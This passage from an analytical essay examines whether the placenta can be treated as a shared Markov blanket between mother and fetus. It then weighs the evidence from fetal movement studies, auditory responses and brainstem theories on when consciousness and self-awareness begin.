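Active inference divides the blanket into *sensory states*, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active states*, through which the inside affects the outside. For a single cell, membrane receptors could be sensory states, and the release of a chemical could be an active state.

An invented example shows how the placenta could act as a Markov blanket. Suppose a pregnant woman is stressed half the time and calm the other half. The amount of stress hormone crossing her placenta is high 80 percent of the time when she is stressed and 20 percent of the time when she is calm. The fetus is restless 90 percent of the time when this amount is high and 10 percent of the time when it is low. Nothing else about the mother affects the fetus.

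Her state then predicts that of the fetus. When she is stressed, the fetus is restless 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), compared with 26 percent when she is calm. But if an observer already knows that the hormone level is high, the chance is 90 percent either way. The mother is stressed in 80 percent of the cases with a high level, so

p(stressed, restless | high) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

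The same holds when the level is low, so the placenta is a Markov blanket between the two.

Now suppose that the mother's raised voice and abrupt movements also reach the fetus, through the wall of the uterus and the amniotic fluid. When the hormone level is high, the fetus is restless 95 percent of the time if she is stressed and 70 percent if she is calm. Its overall chance of being restless at that level is still 90 percent (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7), but now

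p(stressed, restless | high) = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

This is more than 0.72, so the formula no longer holds. Even if we know everything about the placenta, knowing the mother's state gives us further information about the fetus.

Real pregnancies are like the second version. *The fetus/infant* follows *Nested selves* in treating the placenta as "analogous to a Markov blanket", but it also lists the mother's voice and heartbeat among the signals that reach the fetus. It cites a study in which babies who had repeatedly heard a melody in the last weeks of pregnancy showed a heart-rate response to it a month after birth. The melody reached them as sound, not through the placenta, and a fetus's kicks also reach the mother without passing through it.

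Adding the missing routes to the blanket solves the problem in the example. Once an observer also knows how loud the mother's voice is and how she is moving, he can learn nothing more about the fetus from her stress. The blanket then includes the placenta, vibrations in the amniotic fluid, and pressure on the uterine wall. It is a list of the ways mother and fetus affect each other and doesn't correspond to any single organ.

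### What a "shared" blanket is

In *Nested selves*, the shared blanket belongs to two self-organising systems, one nested within the other, that exchange resources and information. In terms of the formula, this most naturally means that the same states both separate and connect the two systems. For instance, a hormone that the placenta releases into the mother's blood is an active state for the fetal side and a sensory state for the mother.

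But sharing in this sense is easy to achieve. The formula stays the same if I and E change places, so a blanket that separates the fetus from the mother also separates the mother from the fetus. Two people on the telephone also share a blanket if they can affect each other only through the line. Pregnancy differs because one system lies inside the other and both contribute tissue to the organ between them. These are anatomical facts, and the statistical description adds no evidence that mother and fetus share a self.

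Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, make a more general objection. They distinguish a "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which is a tool for reasoning about the variables in a model, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. They argue that proponents of the free energy principle often move from the tool to the boundary without defending the extra assumptions this requires. In the example above, the placenta was a blanket as long as the model left out sound, but a modeller's choice of variables cannot change where a fetus ends.

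One reply is that a blanket was never meant to be a physical wall. *Cognition coming about* (2020), published before the journal version of the objection, applies blankets to abstract states as well as physical boundaries. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats the blanket as a formal description of a boundary that living processes produce. *A Matter of Time* (2026) goes further, replacing the search for a single blanket around each organism with a search for many nested, partly overlapping blankets around processes in the body. It allows that some of these blankets may not be real boundaries, and counts a blanket as biologically meaningful only if it corresponds to actual relations of measurement and control.

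This reply works, but it reduces what *Nested selves* can get from the formalism, because researchers have to find out how mother and fetus regulate each other before they can tell which blankets matter. Partly overlapping blankets suit pregnancy better than a single boundary, and they fit well with the view that mother and fetus overlap.

### From the placenta to the skin

*The fetus/infant* (2026) extends the idea of a placental boundary into a theory of attachment, the emotional bond between a child and its caregivers. It proposes that the infant's blanket re-forms at birth at the skin and the mother's breast, which now carry touch, smell, warmth and milk. The infant acts on its caregiver by crying, making other vocal sounds and moving. In this account, the fetus's model of itself and the mother's model partly overlap before birth, and the boundary between them becomes clearer as the infant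 develops.

The paper also treats mother and child together as a higher-level agent that works to keep their relationship stable. If care is consistent, the infant learns to predict with confidence what will happen when it seeks closeness. If care is unpredictable, these expectations stay imprecise. The paper proposes that this difference directly causes secure or insecure attachment.

The new boundary has the same gap as the old one. A newborn also receives sights and sounds from people who are not touching it, and many babies never feed at the breast. The fetus already has skin, so birth changes what the skin touches more than it creates a new surface. The authors acknowledge that fathers and other caregivers can take the mother's role, which means the breast cannot be essential to the blanket.

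*The fetus/infant* presents a model and hypotheses supported by earlier studies, but no new measurements. It acknowledges that nobody has shown that a fetus has the expectations about a caregiver that attachment theory describes. Researchers could test its claim about the placenta more directly by recording a mother's heart rate, her fetus's heart rate and the blood flow through the placenta at the same time. They could then check whether the mother's heart rate still helps to predict the fetus's after accounting for blood flow. If it does, blood flow alone is not the blanket, and they could add sound and movement to the analysis to see whether the remaining connection disappears.

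## Fetal movement and the beginnings of conscious experience

In *Back to square one*, Ciaunica, Safron and Delafield-Butt (2021) connect the facts about pregnancy to consciousness. The connection needs an argument, because two organisms can regulate their bodies together, and even share an organ, without either of them feeling anything. They extend Ciaunica's complaint about detached, visual examples to consciousness science, which they think tacitly relies on adult vision. They argue that experiences belong to subjects, and that subjects are first of all living bodies that have to preserve themselves in precarious surroundings. Because such bodies develop, they think researchers who want to know what consciousness is should begin by asking how experience arises. A new human subject's nearest environment is another subject's body, where the fetus already combines signals from its own body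 and starts its own movements. They conclude that these shared beginnings "may have a crucial impact" on how people experience themselves and the world throughout life.

The complaint is largely fair. Researchers look for consciousness in infants using *markers*, signs that accompany it in adults who can report what they experience. Passos-Ferreira (2024), in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?*, reviews several markers, including one that relies on vision. If four dots appear around an object just after an adult has looked at it, the adult may never become aware of the object, probably because the dots disrupt feedback within the visual system. Infants under seven months are immune to this effect, perhaps because they lack the feedback. If so, they would lack conscious vision according to recurrent processing theory, which says that consciousness depends on feedback loops in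 the sensory cortex, but they could still feel someone touching them.

*Back to square one* also compares neuroscientific theories of consciousness with the evidence about fetuses. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network of long-range neurons makes it available across the brain. In integrated information theory, consciousness requires a system whose parts influence one another in loops. As usually stated, neither theory requires a body that moves. Safron's own theory holds that integrated information and a global workspace produce consciousness only in a system that uses them to model the world and control a body. If he is right, fetal movement is directly relevant to whether a fetus could be conscious, whereas under the other two theories it only indicates what the brain can do.

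### Movement before touch

Researchers usually give the age of a fetus as its *gestational age*, counted in weeks from the mother's last menstrual period. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica (2024) report in *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in utero* that an embryo first bends its head or rump to the side at seven weeks and two days, and moves its trunk and limbs by eight weeks. They argue that by the second trimester some movements are actions, meaning that the fetus adjusts them in advance to the sensations they will produce.

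*Evidence of early development of action planning in the human foetus* (Zoia and Castiello, 2007) describes eight fetuses filmed for 20 minutes each at 14, 18 and 22 weeks with four-dimensional ultrasound, which gives a moving three-dimensional image. At 22 weeks, hands moving towards the eye had a lower top speed than hands moving towards the mouth, reached that speed sooner and spent longer slowing down. The eye is smaller and more delicate than the mouth, so the researchers inferred that the fetus anticipates how the touch will feel.

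Zoia, Blason and colleagues (2013), in *The Development of Upper Limb Movements*, followed eight babies from 14 weeks of gestation to their first birthday. At 22 weeks, they compared 11 movements to the eye with 12 to the mouth. The ultrasound machine took four images a second, so a movement lasting just under two seconds appears in only seven or eight images. The babies still slowed down earlier for the eye at one month, but at two and three months they slowed down earlier for the mouth. An eye is no less delicate at three months than before birth, so delicacy cannot be the whole explanation. Zoia and colleagues suggest that leaving the womb changes how infants plan movements. This is plausible because an arm is much heavier in air than in fluid. But the reversal is uncertain, because it is based on only five movements to the eye at two months and three at three months.

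In *Wired to Be Social*, Castiello, Becchio and colleagues (2010) used the same technique with five pairs of twins at 14 and 18 weeks. Two judges unaware of the study's purpose sorted the arm movements by where the hand ended up. Movements to the other twin took longest and had the longest slowing phase. Even at 14 weeks, movements to the eye took longer than those to the mouth. Castiello and colleagues conclude that twins plan social actions from that age.

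They also say that these actions predominate over self-directed ones, but their counts contradict this. At 18 weeks, 148 of the 328 movements ended at the fetus's own eye or mouth, and 96 at its twin. The share that ended at the twin had risen from 9 to 29 percent since week 14, but growing twins also have less room to move without touching each other. The difference in speed is harder to explain by crowding, but it could still have a mechanical cause. A hand that meets a soft, moving body may slow down differently from one that meets the wall of the uterus, whatever the fetus was aiming at.

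Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica write that by 18 weeks the fetus moves its hands with "prospective awareness of their sensory effects". That is too early for single fetuses. Castiello and colleagues note that at 14 and 18 weeks single fetuses do not move their hands differently toward the eye than toward the mouth, and they suggest that twins may mature faster. The evidence from hand speed therefore supports 22 weeks in single pregnancies and an earlier date only in ten twins. Parma and colleagues (2017) later measured the arm movements of 29 fetuses to look for early signs of handedness, but Zoia and Castiello took part in that study, so no independent group has yet confirmed the effect.

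Mouth movements provide separate evidence. Nadja Reissland and her colleagues scanned 15 fetuses once a month from 24 to 36 weeks. At first, the fetuses mostly opened their mouths after a hand touched them, but they increasingly did so before the hand arrived as they grew older. *Newborns' early attuning to hand-to-mouth coordinated actions* describes this as a development from purposeless movements to organised ones that prepare for feeding. An earlier Japanese study found that, from about 19 weeks, fetuses opened their mouths before the hand arrived.

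A reflex triggered by touch cannot happen before the touch, so these results rule out the simplest explanation. However, the fetus may not be predicting a sensation. Signals from the moving arm could trigger the mouth movement, or one motor command could drive both. The gradual change with age fits learning, but also a nervous system that matures on a fixed schedule. The movements can reasonably be called anticipatory in the sense that they are organised ahead of contact. Calling them "acting with knowledge", as Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica do, requires evidence about what the fetus represents.

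### Self and other

Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica also credit the fetus with awareness of the difference between self and non-self. When a fetus touches its own cheek, it feels the touch in both its hand and its cheek, but when it touches the uterine wall, it feels the touch only in its hand. It therefore has the information it would need to tell its own body from other things. The twin study suggests that its movements differ depending on whether they are directed at its own body or at something else.

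The physician Alessandra Piontelli observed that fetuses often touch their foreheads near the edge of the area that nerves have reached, and that the touches move with the edge as the nerves grow. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica describe this as testing the boundaries of "self" and "other". But the skin beyond the edge also belongs to the fetus, so the fetus is exploring the boundary between the parts of its body that it can feel and the parts that it cannot yet feel, not the boundary between itself and its mother.

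In another study they cite, fetuses responded when the mother touched her abdomen, but not when another adult did. This does not show that a fetus knows whose touch it is, because a woman who reaches for her belly also tenses her muscles and shifts her weight, and the fetus could be responding to those changes. The result still fits co-embodiment well, since it suggests that the mother's touch reaches the fetus through her whole body.

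Bremner (2022), in *Developmental origins of bodily awareness*, gives a more general reason for caution. Philosophers and psychologists such as Shaun Gallagher and Philippe Rochat have argued that newborns have innate representations of their bodies, or at least components of them. Bremner replies that the abilities they cite are "small pieces of a much larger puzzle". A newborn may match a touch with a sight, for example, without perceiving a single body that has a certain shape and belongs to it. He argues that infants perceive their own bodies in a fragmented and incomplete way, and that fuller representations develop slowly, probably through experience. If he is right about infants, a 22-week fetus is unlikely to perceive its body more fully than they do.

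Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica can accept much of Bremner's argument. They are looking for pre-reflective self-consciousness, which does not require a map of the whole body, and his emphasis on experience suits a theory that traces the self to its early history. But his argument gives reason to doubt that a difference in movement shows an awareness of self and other. A fetus could use several separate routines to control its hand differently near the eye and near its twin, and none of them would need to represent either as "me" or "not me".

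Bremner also suggests that infants may benefit socially from lacking detailed representations of their own bodies. This would be consistent with the part of Ciaunica's work that stresses sharing before separation, but it fits badly with the review's claim that fetuses distinguish self from other so early.

A fetal model of the self, like a prior, need not be conscious. *How to grow a self* describes a hypothetical fetal brain that detects touch and signals from its organs but does not know their causes, so all its input is like noise. A model of the body could develop from regularities in this noise. The paper explicitly does not claim that the fetus consciously detects the stimulation.

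### Responses to unexpected tones

The best evidence for experience before birth comes from hearing. In fetal magnetoencephalography, sensors against the mother's abdomen pick up magnetic fields from the fetal brain. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica report that by 33 weeks these recordings show responses to a change in pitch. These responses alone are weak evidence of experience, because adult brains can register a changed tone without consciousness.

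A more demanding test uses groups of five tones. A listener repeatedly hears four identical tones followed by a different one, and comes to expect the different tone. A group of five identical tones then breaks the pattern, although nothing changes within the group, so a brain has to track the pattern across groups to notice. In awake and attentive adults, a late brain response follows the unexpected group. Passos-Ferreira writes that this response is absent in comatose patients and in adults who are asleep or not paying attention, which makes it a promising marker of consciousness.

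The neuroscientist Julia Moser and her colleagues found a similar response in awake newborns in their first week, and then in fetuses older than 35 weeks. Passos-Ferreira reasons that anyone who counts the newborn result as evidence of consciousness should count the fetal result too. But she cautions that infants might detect these patterns unconsciously, even though nobody has observed this in adults, and that chemicals in the womb sedate the fetus. Sedation makes the result harder to interpret because fetuses near term spend most of their time in sleep-like states, and the adult response disappears in sleep. Either these fetuses were awake enough to listen, or the marker works differently before birth.

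This evidence is also of limited use to Ciaunica. Tones played from outside the mother's body have little to do with bodily self-awareness or with sharing a body. The movements that might involve a bodily self appear in single fetuses at about 22 weeks, roughly 13 weeks before the best sign of experience, so she needs a reason to think that these earlier movements are conscious.

### Cortex and brainstem

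Ciaunica's papers differ on when fetal agency begins. A 2021 draft of *The first prior* treats the fetus as reflexive until the thalamus and cortex connect around week 20. The 2024 review puts agency earlier and emphasises the brainstem, which it says integrates the body's signals before the cortex responds to specific senses.

The change seems to come partly from her coauthor. In *Autism as a developmental disorder in intentional movement and affective engagement*, Trevarthen and Delafield-Butt (2013) had already located a "primary self-consciousness" in fetal movements. They stress that the core chemical systems of the subcortical brain, which later help select and evaluate experiences, appear after the eighth week.

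The evidence on movement does not settle which version is right, because the difference in hand speed in single fetuses appears after week 20 and is compatible with both. Only the movements of twins, and perhaps the early mouth movements, are evidence of purposeful action before then. The date of week 20 is also imprecise. Fibres from the thalamus gather in a temporary layer beneath the cortex at about that time, but they grow into the cortex itself mainly after week 24, and Passos-Ferreira dates a working thalamocortical system to about week 26. If consciousness requires that system, a fetus at 22 weeks is not yet conscious, even if it moves its hand carefully towards its eye.

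*When does consciousness arise?* (2026) defends the alternative. Drawing on Antonio Damasio's work, it argues that consciousness begins with feelings about the state of the body, such as hunger, pain and being too cold, and that these feelings depend on nuclei in the upper brainstem. *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?* also appeals to brainstem functions, which develop earlier than cortical ones, and cites the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. He drew attention to children born with almost no cortex who still smile, laugh and show preferences for familiar people.

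This theory fits Ciaunica's view better, because it ties consciousness to the bodily regulation that mother and fetus carry out together. The children Merker described show that complex emotional behaviour does not need much cortex. But whether they feel anything is still a question, as it is for the fetus, and their behaviour is much richer than a fetus's. A brainstem theory allows for experience at 22 weeks, but so far the movements do not show that it occurs. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica themselves say that researchers still have to establish the link between early perception, bodily self-consciousness and subjective experience.

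### The exchange with Bayne

In 2023 the philosopher Tim Bayne and his colleagues, including Moser, published "Consciousness in the cradle", a review of the evidence on when consciousness begins. One of them summarises its conclusion in *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, writing that the infant's brain is probably capable of conscious experience by birth. Of the existing views the review describes, the earliest place the start of consciousness at 24 to 26 weeks of gestation, when the thalamus and cortex connect, and the latest place it around the first birthday or later.

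*The forgotten body* (2024), a letter from the Lisbon research centre where Ciaunica works, objects that Bayne and his colleagues address only the "easy problem" of when consciousness starts, and not what it calls the "hard problem" of how conscious experiences arise. It also accuses them of tacitly assuming that cortical activity is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

The accusation about sufficiency goes too far. Bayne and his colleagues could reply that they use cortical responses as signs of consciousness, much as a doctor uses a fever as a sign of infection without equating the two. The accusation about necessity is stronger. A range of views that starts when the thalamus and cortex connect leaves out the view that the brainstem is enough for consciousness. Moser told *Scientific American* that the field needs better methods to define and detect early consciousness. The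 magazine notes that many infant behaviours could be automatic, and this applies even more to fetal behaviours.

Ciaunica's side also relies on evidence from adults more than its criticism suggests. Castiello and colleagues interpret slow movements towards a twin as social partly because adults move differently when they reach towards a person than towards an object. A fetus can't report what it feels, so every method has to begin with people who can. A developmental approach still needs comparisons with adults, though it can choose better ones, such as touch instead of vision.

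For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) polled people at two conferences in 2025. Of the 247 who responded, 75 percent believed that newborns are conscious. The largest group, 44 percent, placed the start of consciousness at or after 24 weeks of gestation but before birth. Another 13 percent placed it earlier, outside the range that Bayne and his colleagues had described.

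Only about 11 percent thought that *self*-consciousness begins before birth, while 49 percent put it at six months or later. These answers may not conflict with Ciaunica's view, because the survey did not define the term and many respondents may have been thinking of something more reflective, such as recognising oneself in a mirror, which children usually do only in their second year. The answers about agency conflict with her view more clearly. About 87 percent thought that newborns have sensory experience, and the same share thought that they have emotional experience, but only 35 percent thought that they have experiences of agency. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica place agency at the beginning of conscious experience, in the second trimester. The respondents were mostly academics who chose to take part, and their opinions are not evidence about fetuses, but they show how far the 2024 review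 is from the usual view.

### From a shared body to shared experience

Ciaunica describes perception at the start of life as "co-perceiving a shared world", since the fetus shares time, space and its body with another human being. But two people can be in contact with the same thing and experience it quite differently. When a pregnant woman runs up the stairs, she feels her own heart pounding in her chest, while the fetus, if it is conscious, hears the same heart as a faster beat around it.

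Merleau-Ponty made a much stronger claim about infants and their caregivers. *Merleau-Ponty on shared emotions and the joint ownership thesis* (Krueger, 2013) explains it as the view that some early experiences are each a single experience given to more than one subject. If a baby and its father enjoy a game, for example, there might be one enjoyment that belongs to both of them.

Pregnancy gives this thesis little support, although it involves closer contact than any game. No nerves run from the mother to the fetus through the umbilical cord. They affect each other only through chemicals, sound, warmth and pressure, which each nervous system processes separately. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are a better candidate for joint ownership. They were born joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue connecting their thalami, and their family reports that each can sense some of what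 the other sees and feels.

Ciaunica could defend the more modest claim that late in pregnancy two streams of experience influence each other. The exchange of kicks and belly rubs could be an example. For this to be shared experience even in a loose sense, the fetus has to be conscious. The evidence from tones makes that plausible for the last weeks of pregnancy, but it doesn't support shared experience at 22 weeks, when the body is already just as shared.

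*Back to square one* emphasises that the body around the fetus belongs to someone with experiences of her own. In rare cases, doctors have kept brain-dead pregnant women on life support for weeks or months, and some of their babies were born healthy. These women had no experiences to share, but with medical help their bodies kept warming and feeding the fetus. The fetus did lose its mother's voice, her walking and her daily rhythms of activity and rest. If these losses affect how a self develops, a mother's experience matters because of what it does to her body. This bodily influence is enough to support the paper's conclusion that our bodily beginnings may shape later experience, even if the fetus does not share its mother's experience.
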